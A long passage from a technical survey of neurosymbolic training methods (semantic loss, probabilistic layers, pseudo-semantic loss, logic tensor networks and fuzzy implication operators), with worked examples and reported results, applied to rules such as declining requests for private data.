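Suppose someone asks for an address, and it's unclear from the input whether the address is private. A sensible prediction would be a 50% chance of "private, and the assistant declines" and a 50% chance of "not private, and the assistant answers". Neither case breaks Rule A. But a network with two independent outputs can only represent this as 0.5 for *private* and 0.5 for *decline*. Multiplying the probabilities then gives a 0.25 chance of "private, and the assistant doesn't decline", so the loss is 0.29. The loss reaches zero only if the network gives *private* a probability of 0 or *decline* a probability of 1.

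van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that this happens with every formula. With independent outputs, semantic loss reaches its minimum only when the network is certain of enough propositions to guarantee the formula, whatever the others turn out to be. The resulting confidence has no basis in the evidence.

They also prove that the minima are often disconnected, which makes training harder. For "exactly one of three", the loss is zero only at three isolated points, one for each answer. To move from the first answer to the second, a network must pass through outputs with a higher loss, such as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, where the loss is 0.69.

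Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) attribute the overconfidence to missing negative examples in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*. In their experiment, pairs of MNIST digits represent a red and a green light, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Each training label records only whether the pair satisfies "at most one light is on". For pairs that violate the formula, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of violation. Networks with independent outputs learned to classify the individual digits almost perfectly, although no label identified a digit. Without the violating pairs, the networks predicted "both off" for every input, even when both lights were on.

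A network with a single joint output for the four combinations did worse. Such an output can represent any dependence between the lights, but the network put most of the probability on one of the three permitted combinations regardless of which permitted pair it was given.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues responded in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) that the violating pairs in the traffic-light task reveal what a 1 looks like, so only one reading of the digits fits the labels. They chose a task where two readings fit, in which the label is whether two digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all these labels right. This is a reasoning shortcut, a solution that satisfies the formula with the wrong meanings attached to the propositions. All 20 of their networks with independent outputs learned to predict the labels,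 but 11 did so with the digits swapped.

To reflect the ambiguity, a network should give half the probability to "0, then 1" and half to "1, then 0". Independent outputs of 0.5 would instead spread it over all four combinations and get the labels wrong half the time. A joint output can represent the ambiguity, but van Krieken and colleagues also had to change the loss to reward an even spread over the valid combinations. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 55 percentage points with independent outputs, 45 with a joint output and ordinary semantic loss, and about 7 with a joint output and the changed loss.

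Neither side's experiments refute the other's. Independent outputs can work very well when the training data determine what each proposition means, but they can't represent the remaining uncertainty when the data don't. Marra and colleagues call independence a modelling choice, which seems right.

For penalties on written rules, the lack of negative examples is the more pressing problem. A developer who wants Rule A to hold every time has no examples on which the formula should fail, so training on the penalty alone is the setup that collapsed to "both off". Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires note that semantic loss is normally combined with an ordinary loss on labelled data, which may prevent the collapse. For Rule A, the labels would need to mark some requests as private or not private, because otherwise the network can bring the penalty to zero by classifying nothing as private.

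Some newer methods weaken the independence assumption while keeping computation fast. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that fills in the propositions over several steps. The outputs are independent within each step, but each step is conditioned on the values already filled in. For the ambiguous address, the model could first choose "private" and then predict "decline" based on that choice. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to reasoning shortcuts, describes the underlying idea as mixing several readings instead of committing to one.

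### Semantic probabilistic layers

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use the same kind of circuit to build the hard output layer described earlier. For an input x and a truth assignment y, the layer computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the probability the network gives to the assignment, c is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the sum of q over all satisfying assignments. In the "exactly one" example, Z is 0.582. The first answer's probability rises from 0.504 to 0.504 / 0.582 = 0.866, the other two valid answers get 0.093 and 0.041, and all invalid answers get 0.

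If q treats the outputs as independent, semantic loss is −log Z. The layer doesn't need that assumption. Ahmed and colleagues let q be a weighted mixture of several predictions, each of which treats the outputs as independent. A mixture of two is enough to express the ambiguous address, with one predicting "private, decline" and the other "not private, answer".

The layer and the penalty train the underlying network differently because log Z(x) has opposite signs in their losses. For a correct answer y, the layer's loss is −log q(y | x) + log Z(x), whereas semantic loss adds −log Z(x) to the ordinary loss. Training with the layer therefore doesn't reward the network for the total probability it gives to valid answers, because dividing by Z(x) corrects for any shortfall. This may be why the networks that Konathala and colleagues trained with a similar layer produced so many invalid paths after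 the layer was removed.

Ahmed and colleagues reran both tasks from 2018 and added the 12×12 Warcraft maps:

| Method | Paths: valid / correct | Sushi: valid / correct | Warcraft: valid / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 7.0% / 5.6% | 2.7% / 1.0% | 56.9% / 55.0% |
| Semantic loss | 75.2% / 28.5% | 69.8% / 15.0% | 61.2% / 59.4% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% / 37.6% | 100% / 20.8% | 100% / 78.2% |

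The layer guarantees the first figure in each pair, but it also raised the second on every task. On the Warcraft maps, semantic loss raised the share of valid paths by only about four percentage points, far less than on the small grids. The circuit for those maps had a size of around 10 billion, which helps explain why the same kind of layer timed out when Konathala and colleagues tried it on equally large maps.

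The layer is the better choice when the formula is certainly right and the circuit is small enough. For doubtful formulas, *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) recommends semantic loss with a small weight. Both methods need a probability for every proposition, but a language model supplies only probabilities for the next token.

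## Semantic loss for models that write text token by token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the text so far. The probability of a whole text y is the product of these steps:

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

Semantic loss needs the total probability of all texts that satisfy the formula. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10¹¹⁷ texts of 25 tokens. When outputs are independent, a circuit can avoid listing every case by computing each partial sum once and reusing it. In a language model, a different first token changes all the later probabilities, so the partial sums can't be reused. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, point out that for such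 models it is #P-hard to compute the probability of even one simple proposition, such as "the tenth token is *address*".

### The pseudo-semantic loss

Their solution is to look only at the neighbourhood of one sampled text. Imagine a model that writes two tokens, first "private" or "public" and then "decline" or "answer". It gives "private, decline" and "public, answer" a probability of 0.4 each, and the other two texts 0.1 each. Only "private, answer" breaks Rule A, so the true probability of satisfying the rule is 0.9. The pseudo-semantic loss estimates this probability in five steps:

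1. Sample a text from the model, say "private, decline".
2. At each position, swap in every other token while keeping the rest of the text, and compute the probability of each result. Here "public, decline" and "private, answer" both have 0.1.
3. Rescale the probabilities at each position so that they add up to 1. Given "decline", the first token is "private" with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Given "private", the second token is "decline" with probability 0.8.
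4. Treat the positions as independent and pass these probabilities through the formula's circuit. The result is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84.
5. Take the negative logarithm, 0.17, and differentiate it with respect to the model's parameters.

The full definition averages the result of step 4 over samples before taking the logarithm. These are the values for all four possible samples:

| Sampled text | How often | Local probability of satisfying Rule A |
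|---|---|---|
| private, decline | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| public, answer | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| private, answer | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| public, decline | 0.1 | 0.36 |

The average is 0.80 instead of 0.90. The sample that breaks the rule gets the best value, and a harmless one gets the worst. This happens because step 3 evaluates each swap with the other token fixed, while step 4 allows both to change at once. The approximation ignores how changes at different positions depend on each other.

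The local distribution also gives almost no weight to texts far from the sample. Ahmed and colleagues measured this on GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019. The local distribution had an average entropy of 35 bits, roughly equivalent to choosing among 2³⁵ equally likely texts, compared with 81 bits for GPT-2 itself. Near the sample, the two distributions were fairly close, with a divergence of 4.8 bits. But an answer that declines a request and one that discloses the data may share hardly any tokens, so sampling the first provides little information about the probability of the second. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't clear what the method can guarantee in general.

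### Results on puzzles, paths and toxic text

The first tests used small networks on sudoku puzzles with ten blanks and on the 12×12 Warcraft maps:

| Network | Sudoku solved | Valid paths | Lowest-cost paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs at once | 16.8% | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| All outputs at once, semantic loss | 22.1% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| One output at a time | 22.4% | 76.6% | 62.0% |
| One output at a time, pseudo-semantic loss | 28.2% | 79.0% | 66.0% |

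On the maps, most of the improvement in valid paths came from predicting each step based on the earlier ones, without any formula. The semantic loss added 2.4 percentage points there and 5.8 on sudoku.

In the GPT-2 test, the formula required that the text contain no word from a list of swear words and slurs. Ahmed and colleagues first had GPT-2 generate 100,000 texts and fine-tuned it on the less toxic half, a method from earlier work. They then added the pseudo-semantic loss, centred on the toxic half instead of on fresh samples, because small changes to a toxic text usually leave it toxic. Swapping every token into every position took too much memory, so they used only the 10 most likely harmless tokens and the 470 most likely listed ones.

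The table shows how many prompts led to at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. In the last column, a filter also set the probability of every listed word to zero while the model was writing.

| Model | No filter | Listed words banned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.1% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned on its less toxic texts | 14.1% | 10.7% |
| Fine-tuned, with pseudo-semantic loss | 9.8% | 9.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the drop, and the formula for about four points. Fine-tuning made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and adding the loss didn't worsen this further. The same classifier, Perspective API, selected the training texts and scored the results, so the figures may partly reflect its systematic errors.

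### Constraints on tokens and constraints on meaning

With the filter on, plain GPT-2 never wrote a listed word, yet 27.9% of prompts still produced a toxic text. A sentence such as "Ask someone with a working brain to explain it to you" contains no swear word or slur, so it satisfies the rule "these words never appear", but it breaks the rule "the answer is not insulting". Conversely, an answer that explains what a slur means can contain the word without insulting anyone.

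*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) calls these syntactic and semantic constraints. A syntactic constraint restricts which tokens may appear where, so a compiler can turn it into a circuit. A semantic constraint needs a verifier, usually a neural network that reads the whole text and estimates whether it has a property such as politeness. Compiling even a single neuron into a circuit is NP-hard, so the exact methods don't apply. *Decline* in Rule A is semantic, but *delete* in Rule B can be syntactic if the assistant deletes files only through a fixed command.

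Training on a token constraint can still affect more than the constrained tokens. The model with pseudo-semantic loss and no filter produced toxic text for 20.1% of the most toxic prompts, compared with 27.1% for the fine-tuned model with the words banned. Penalising the words apparently made the model less likely to write the kind of text in which they occur. A developer can't rely on this effect to protect private data, because a home address consists of ordinary words and numbers.

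Some newer methods steer the model while it writes, without changing its parameters. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) builds a similar local distribution around a sample, then draws a text that is certain to satisfy a token constraint. The guarantee covers only the expressions on the list.

To steer the meaning of the text, the 2025 method drafts a continuation for each likely next token and runs the verifier on the draft. It uses the verifier's gradient to estimate the average score of similar continuations, then raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. On 400 prompts, this reduced the share for which Llama 3.2 1B wrote at least one toxic text in ten attempts from 37.25% to 0.25%. Writing several complete texts and keeping the one the verifier scored highest reduced it to 2.75%. The same classifier steered the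 model and scored the result, so the experiment shows that the method satisfies its verifier, but not whether people would find the texts inoffensive.

### Fine-tuning for consistent answers

A language model can also give a probability for a whole proposition when asked a yes-or-no question. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) ask "Is a daffodil a flower?" and use the probability that the next token is "yes". Each proposition has its own prompt, so they treat the answers as independent and apply the original semantic loss to formulas that link the propositions.

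Suppose a model gives "a daffodil is a flower" 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" 0.6. The rule *flower* → *mortal* then holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. Training can raise this figure by making the model doubt that daffodils are flowers. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, had already noticed that consistency alone can damage factual accuracy, and they solved the problem by adding the known fact to the formula:

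*flower* ∧ (*flower* → *mortal*)

Only one truth assignment satisfies this, with both propositions true. The loss is now the same as in ordinary training on two labelled facts, and the rule supplies the second label.

The 2025 experiments used a collection of simple facts and 2,224 general rules. The training facts were about seven subjects, including albatrosses, daffodils and computers, and the test facts were about 85 others. These are the results for Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. The last column counts only rules whose antecedent the model accepts:

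| Method | F1 on facts | Share of rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| External logic solver corrects the answers | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Consistency transferred well to the new subjects. Calanzone and colleagues suggest this is because the test subjects resemble the training ones, as a cockerel resembles an albatross. Ordinary fine-tuning failed because about 90% of the facts were false, and the model learned to call everything false. When both methods trained on 75% of the available facts, including some that otherwise had to be inferred, each satisfied 98% of the rules. As with the digit images, the formula helped most when labels were scarce.

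Llama 2 7B, a larger model, shows what can go wrong when the formula covers only part of what consistency requires:

| Training of Llama 2 7B | F1 on facts | Implications satisfied | Opposite answers to a statement and its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Implications only | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Implications and negations | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

After training on implications alone, the model gave "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" the same answer almost every time. The formula did not require the two answers to differ.

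Calanzone and colleagues also tested whether the training transfers to less familiar material, using chains of scientific reasoning such as why melting ice keeps its mass. The implications-only model satisfied 98% of the steps, whatever the length of the chain. This is weak evidence of transfer, because every statement in the test is true and a model that always says yes would satisfy every implication. When the prompt asked for yes or no, the model did not answer "no" to any of the 2,635 statements. The model also trained on negations satisfied about 69% of the steps, while the untrained model satisfied 87% on the shortest chains and 63% on the longest.

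A third test gives better evidence of transfer. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the properties of six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, then tested it on 432 narrower ones. F1 on facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72. However, consistency fell from 0.84 to 0.59 when the model had to infer from a false consequent that the antecedent was false.

### Recent work on consistency

Larger models don't automatically satisfy such constraints. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured how often the next-token probabilities of twelve pre-trained models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, satisfied a constraint better than chance would. For a statement and its negation, they did so in only 16–23% of cases. For implications such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal", the figure fell from 80% for the smallest Gemma 3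 model to 45% for the largest one tested. The researchers caution that this doesn't make larger models worse reasoners overall.

They also prove that ordinary next-token training is a special case of semantic loss, in which the formula is true exactly when every token of the observed text is a correct continuation. They measure how informative a formula is by how few truth assignments satisfy it. An implication like Rule A rules out one assignment in four and carries 0.415 bits, while a text of *n* tokens carries *n* bits. Training on logical rules instead of text would therefore probably weaken the training signal, although rules may still be useful as an addition.

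*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent, and likewise adds an ordinary loss on correct answers to prevent trivial solutions. Its proposed constraints include consistency between a model's normative judgements, so the method could also be applied to written norms.

A reported gain from semantic loss may not come from the logical formula. In *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, Deshmukh and Gupta (2026) trained a small Gemma model to decide whether one event in a described chain causes another. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered "yes" every time and was right in 27.7% of cases. With what they call semantic loss, it reached 70.4%, but it had scored 70.1% before any fine-tuning. The added term is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. If the training labels are right, this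 term only gives the ordinary loss a slightly larger weight, so the logic is unlikely to explain the difference between the two fine-tuned models.

Yes-or-no questions have a further limitation for behavioural rules like Rule A. A model could satisfy the formula by learning to answer "yes" to both "Is this address private?" and "Should an assistant decline to share it?" It might still give out the address when a user asks for it, because the loss was computed only from its answers to questions about the rule.

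## Logic tensor networks, or general rules with degrees of truth

Semantic loss works on a fixed list of propositions, but Rule A covers every possible request. Training can handle this by applying the same formula to one request at a time. That stops working when a rule connects several individuals, as in "every deletion has some user who confirmed it". In propositional logic, this rule needs a separate proposition for each pair of user and deletion, so each new user adds more propositions.

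First-order logic handles such rules with three additions. A variable such as *x* stands for any individual of some kind. A predicate such as *Private* is a property or relation that is true or false of individuals. The quantifiers are ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). The two rules then become:

∀x (*Private*(x) → *Decline*(x))

∀d ∃u *Confirmed*(u, d)

d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) explain in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* why the usual design, with one neuron for each proposition, can't cope with this. The individuals may be unlimited in number, and so may the propositions about them. Most newer systems therefore feed the individual into the network as an input, and one output neuron gives the truth of *Private* for whatever request comes in.

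### Real Logic

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) built a whole logic on this idea in *Logic Tensor Networks*. In Real Logic, as they named it, every symbol has a grounding in numbers. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) expanded it in a longer paper, also called *Logic Tensor Networks*, and most later work follows their version:

| Symbol | Example | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | one particular request | a vector of numbers |
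| Variable | x, any request | a list of such vectors |
| Function | the sender of x | a function from vectors to vectors |
| Predicate | *Private* | a network with an output between 0 and 1 |
| Connective | → | arithmetic on degrees of truth |
| Quantifier | ∀, ∃ | a kind of average |

Badreddine and colleagues recommend using the product version of fuzzy logic for the connectives, which turns "if a then b" into 1 − a + ab. Other versions behave differently in training. With any version, the score depends partly on how the designer words the formula.

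The quantifiers are the new part. For n individuals with degrees of truth a₁ to aₙ, the formulas are:

for all: 1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

exists: ( (1/n) Σ aᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

"For all" averages the errors, meaning the distances from full truth, and "exists" averages the degrees of truth. The designer chooses the exponent p, which is at least 1, and at p = 1 both formulas give the ordinary mean. As p grows, "for all" approaches the lowest degree of truth in the list and "exists" approaches the highest.

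Suppose a company wants every deletion to have some authorised user who confirmed it:

∀d ∃u (*Confirmed*(u, d) ∧ *Authorised*(u))

Carraro, Serafini and Aiolli (2024) take a formula of exactly this shape through their software library in *LTNtorch*. First the program lists the deletions and users as vectors. It runs *Confirmed* on every pair and *Authorised* on every user, and multiplies the results for "and". Then it averages over users for "exists", and finally over deletions for "for all". With two files and two users, and p = 2 throughout, the numbers might be:

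| | User 1 (authorised: 0.9) | User 2 (authorised: 0.2) | Some user |
|---|---|---|---|
| File A | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 0.64 |
| File B | 0 × 0.9 = 0 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.14 |

The whole rule has a truth of 0.34. Gradient descent can follow the calculation backwards from this number to the parameters of both predicates.

File A scores lower than it should. User 1 confirmed the deletion and is almost certainly authorised, but "some user" comes out at only 0.64 because user 2 lowers the average. In logic, one witness is enough to make "some user" true, however many other users there are. Here, one perfect witness among 100 users, with the rest at 0, gives a truth of 0.10 at p = 2 and 0.46 at p = 6. Training can therefore raise the score by making *Confirmed* true of users who never confirmed anything.

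### "For all" as an average

Take the rule "every answer to a private-data request declines", and four answers with truths 1, 1, 1 and 0. In logic the rule is false, and it would be just as false with four breaches. In Real Logic its truth depends on p and on how many good answers surround the bad one:

| p | One breach in 4 answers | One breach in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
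| 2 | 0.50 | 0.968 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.684 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.292 |

When "for all" is computed as an average, good answers can make up for bad ones. Suppose one model's four answers have truths 1, 1, 1 and 0, and another model's answers all have a truth of 0.7. At p = 1 the first model scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, even though one of its answers breaks the rule completely. At p = 2 it scores lower, 0.50 to 0.70. Badreddine and colleagues acknowledge this change of meaning, writing that a low p makes the formula mean that the property holds for "some" individuals, and a higher p that it holds for "most".

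Setting p very high can harm training because the exponent also determines how strongly the gradient pushes each answer towards full truth. At p = 1, every answer gets the same push. At p = 2, an answer with an error of 0.9 gets nine times the push of an answer with an error of 0.1, and at p = 6 it gets about 59,000 times the push. Training then corrects little except the worst case, which may be a mislabelled example. Badreddine and colleagues warn that optimisers which concentrate on outliers generalise badly and tend to get stuck. They mostly train with p = 2, then use p = 5 to measure how true a rule is of the finished network.

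The software library *sLTN* (2026) also defaults to p = 2 and lets users raise p during training. For debugging and evaluation, it can replace the average with the minimum, so that a single breach counts in full. A developer who trains on the average should at least evaluate with the minimum.

Cases the rule doesn't apply to can also raise the average. Suppose 100 requests come in, and only the four above ask for private data. The other 96 satisfy *Private*(x) → *Decline*(x) automatically, with a truth of 1. At p = 2, the rule's truth over all 100 requests is 0.90, even though one of the four private requests led to a disclosure. To prevent this, Badreddine and colleagues provide guarded quantifiers, which average only over individuals that pass a test. The guarded version, "For all x such that x is private, *Decline*(x)", is equivalent to the original rule in ordinary logic, but its truth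 here is 0.50.

The guard has to be a yes-or-no test, and no gradient passes through it. This helps with Rule A because training can't improve the score by lowering the model's estimate of what is private. But someone has to supply the answer for every request.

### Training on a sample of the rule

The loss is 1 minus the combined truth of all the rules. Ordinary labels are also written as rules, so a labelled dataset becomes "every request in this pile is private" and "no request in that pile is private". Badreddine and colleagues combine the rules by applying the "for all" formula again, usually with p = 2. This adds a second layer of averaging, so if nine rules out of ten are fully true and Rule A is fully false, the combined truth is still 0.68.

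The rule covers every possible request, but a computer can check only a finite list. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez therefore defined learning as the best fit on a finite set of instances. In current practice, each training step uses an even smaller set, a random batch of often 32 or 64 examples, so "for all x" means "for all x in this batch".

This works poorly for rare breaches. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 private requests in the training data leads to a disclosure. A random batch of 64 leaves that request out 93.6% of the time. If the other answers are perfect, the rule then has a truth of 1 and gives no training signal, whatever the value of p. When the batch does include the breach, the truth at p = 2 is 0.875. The average over batches is 0.992, while the same formula applied to all 1,000 requests gives 0.968. The training figures therefore overstate how true the rule is, even on the training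 data.

Like any penalty, this one doesn't guarantee that the rule holds for requests outside the training data. D'Avila Garcez and Odense note that networks trained this way often don't encode their rules exactly, especially where the rules and data conflict.

### What a truth of 0.95 means

Suppose training ends with Rule A at 0.95, using a guarded "for all" and p = 2. Two very different models could produce this figure. Every answer could have a truth of 0.95, or 399 out of 400 answers could be perfect and the remaining one could give the data away. The figure is therefore not the share of answers that decline, but it does limit the share that breach the rule. If a truth of 0.5 or less counts as a breach, at most 1% of the answers in the list can be breaches. At p = 1, the limit would be 10%.

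The rule's degree of truth also differs from the probability that the rule holds. Suppose 100 answers each have a 0.95 probability of declining, independently of each other. The probability that all 100 decline is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the rule is almost certainly broken and the semantic loss is 5.1. If the same outputs are treated as degrees of truth, "for all" gives 0.95, so the rule counts as nearly true and the loss is 0.05.

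Degrees of truth and probabilities measure different things. In d'Avila Garcez and Odense's example, fuzzy logic treats the world itself as vague, so "it's hot" becomes gradually truer as the temperature rises. In probabilistic logic it either is hot or it isn't, and the number expresses how uncertain we are about which. For Rule A, "this information is sensitive" can reasonably have degrees, since a street name gives away less than a full address. But "the answer contains the address" is either true or false, so 0.95 can only sensibly mean the probability that the network assigns to it.

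The network's output looks the same whether it represents partial truth or doubt, and the literature blurs the difference. Badreddine and colleagues describe a formula's value as the system's degree of confidence that the formula is true, which sounds much more like a probability. A network trained only on yes-or-no labels gets no examples of partial sensitivity, so an output of 0.6 for a street name probably reflects doubt about whether the name is sensitive.

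A low degree of truth can also be misleading. If a classifier gives every positive example a score of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, it classifies them all correctly, but "all positive examples are positive" has a degree of truth of only 0.7.

Fuzzy truth is attractive because computing it takes only one pass through the formula, without counting satisfying assignments. Rules can therefore range over many individuals and pairs of individuals.

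### Early experiments

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez tried the method on 14 imaginary people in two groups, with facts about who smokes, who has cancer and who is friends with whom. They added general rules, including "smoking causes cancer". The facts contradict this rule, because two of the four smokers in the first group don't have cancer. After training, the rule still had a degree of truth of 0.77. The network also inferred that smokers in the second group had cancer, though it had no facts about their health.

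When Badreddine and colleagues repeated the exercise with their newer formulas, they set p = 6 for the rules that friendship is mutual and that nobody is their own friend, and p = 2 for rules that allow exceptions. The trained model only partly followed the rule that friends of smokers smoke, because it conflicted with many of the facts. The model also departed slightly from the recorded facts about the two healthy smokers to fit the rules better. This compromise suits rules of thumb about health, but it also means that a model can learn to violate a prohibition if enough examples contradict it.

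The best-known test of logic tensor networks used pairs of handwritten numbers labelled only with their sum. The rule was that for every pair there exist digits that match the images and add up to the label. The network had to learn to recognise the digits from the sums alone. The table gives the share of test sums it got right. DeepProbLog is an earlier system that computes exact probabilities from logic programs.

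| Task and training examples | Plain network | Logic tensor network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers, 30,000 | 95.95% | 98.04% | 97.20% |
| One-digit numbers, 3,000 | 70.59% | 93.49% | 92.18% |
| Two-digit numbers, 15,000 | 47.19% | 95.37% | 95.16% |
| Two-digit numbers, 1,500 | 2.07% | 88.21% | 87.21% |

The rule helped most when examples were scarce, and fuzzy truth did about as well as exact probability. However, roughly one run in five got stuck at the start, so Badreddine and colleagues averaged the best 10 of 15 runs for both the plain network and their own. The results also depended on p, the exponent for "exists". Setting p = 2 from the start worked poorly because training reinforced whichever digits the untrained network happened to score highest. Raising p gradually from 1 to 6 worked best.

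In a third experiment, the network had to sort 200 points into four groups using only rules, such as "every point belongs to some group" and "no group is empty". It succeeded, with a combined truth of 0.857. A perfect division into four equal groups would score only about 0.85 on these formulas, because each point belongs to one group out of four, and at p = 6 "exists" gives a truth of 0.79 when one case in four is perfectly true.

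### When the rules take over

Adding more rules doesn't always improve a model. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026) trained networks to predict one of two outcomes for a case, such as a hospital stay or a loan application, from its first steps. They took rules from domain experts or mined them from the records. Under one rule, if a patient over 60 waits more than two hours for antibiotics after surgery, complications follow.

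A network can satisfy that rule perfectly by predicting complications for everyone, just as an assistant can satisfy Rule A by declining everything. De Santis and colleagues blame shortcuts of this sort for what happened when they simply added the rules to the labels. These are F1 scores for networks of the same type (LSTMs, which read sequences) on four sets of records:

| Training | Sepsis | Loans 2012 | Loans 2017 | Traffic fines |
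|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ordinary loss | 70.59 | 52.44 | 69.47 | 66.93 |
| Labels as logical rules | 69.10 | 53.18 | 69.71 | 67.31 |
| All rules added | 18.79 | 45.00 | 66.27 | 46.35 |
| Two stages | 75.82 | 57.25 | 70.67 | 68.20 |

The last row is their remedy. For the first five passes through the data, the labels get a weight of 0.8 and the written rules 0.2, so that the network learns the task before it can learn to game the rules. Each rule then gets a score on held-out cases:

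rule score = average truth · exp(−λ · variance of truth)

where λ is 1 or 2. Rules below a threshold drop out, and training continues for 50 more passes with the rest.

The experiments don't separate the weighting from the pruning, so either could account for most of the recovery. The pruning doesn't screen out shortcuts, because a rule that the network satisfies trivially in every case gets the highest possible score, with an average truth of 1 and no variance. Some of the original damage may also come from faulty formulas. One rule is that if there is a medical history review, an examination must follow, but the paper's first-order version joins the two parts with "and", so it requires every case to include a review.

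De Santis and colleagues also built a test set with extra cases that comply with the rules. On the sepsis records, where only 4% of training cases complied, the two-stage network reached an F1 of 89.96, against 73.26 for the ordinary one. Since the extra cases had to agree with both the rules and the labels, the test favours a network trained on those rules.

Pruning makes sense for prediction, because a rule that the records keep contradicting is probably wrong. It would do harm in the case of Rule A. If many answers in the training data disclose private data, the rule's average truth is low and its variance is high, so the procedure deletes it. A developer with a mandatory rule should keep the rule and remove the offending answers from the data.

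## How the choice of "and", "or" and "if–then" changes what is learned

Suppose a model gives *private* a value of 0.8 and *decline* a value of 0.3 for some request. Ordinary logic has one truth table for "if private, then decline", but fuzzy logic can extend it to values between 0 and 1 in many ways. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares many of them. The table below lists five standard ones, with *a* for the antecedent and *c* for the consequent. The last two columns give the gradient of the loss, −ln(score).

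| Implication | Formula | Score | Gradient, *private* | Gradient, *decline* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | 0.44 | 1.59 | −1.82 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + c) | 0.50 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 0.375 | 1.25 | −3.33 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0.30 | 0 | −3.33 |
| Kleene–Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 0.30 | 0 | −3.33 |

All five implications agree with the truth table when both values are 0 or 1. Reichenbach, Łukasiewicz and Kleene–Dienes come from rewriting the rule as "not private, or decline", each with a different version of "or". Under Łukasiewicz, Goguen and Gödel, the rule is fully true whenever the consequent is at least as true as the antecedent.

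### Satisfying a rule by lowering its antecedent

The Reichenbach score is the same number that semantic loss would use, because each proposition occurs only once in the formula. The rule fails only if *private* is true and *decline* is false, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 if the two are independent. The loss is L = −ln(1 − a + ac), and its gradients are:

∂L/∂a = (1 − c) / (1 − a + ac) = 0.7 / 0.44 = 1.59

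∂L/∂c = −a / (1 − a + ac) = −0.8 / 0.44 = −1.82

Gradient descent moves each value against the sign of its gradient, so it makes the model more likely to decline but also less likely to classify the request as private, and the two effects are almost equally strong.

Imagine that training could change the two values directly, in small steps, until the gradient vanished. They would end up here:

| Implication | *private*, from 0.8 | *decline*, from 0.3 |
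|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Goguen | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gödel | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The Reichenbach model learns to decline, but it also learns to classify the request as probably not private. The result also depends on the starting point. If *decline* starts at 0.1, Reichenbach ends with *private* at 0 and *decline* at 0.59. From the same starting point, Kleene–Dienes, which looked harmless in the table, lowers *private* to 0 and leaves *decline* at 0.1, because its gradient goes entirely to whichever of "not private" and "decline" already has the higher truth value. In a real network, the two values share parameters and other losses also affect them, so the paths will differ, but the gradients still point the same way.

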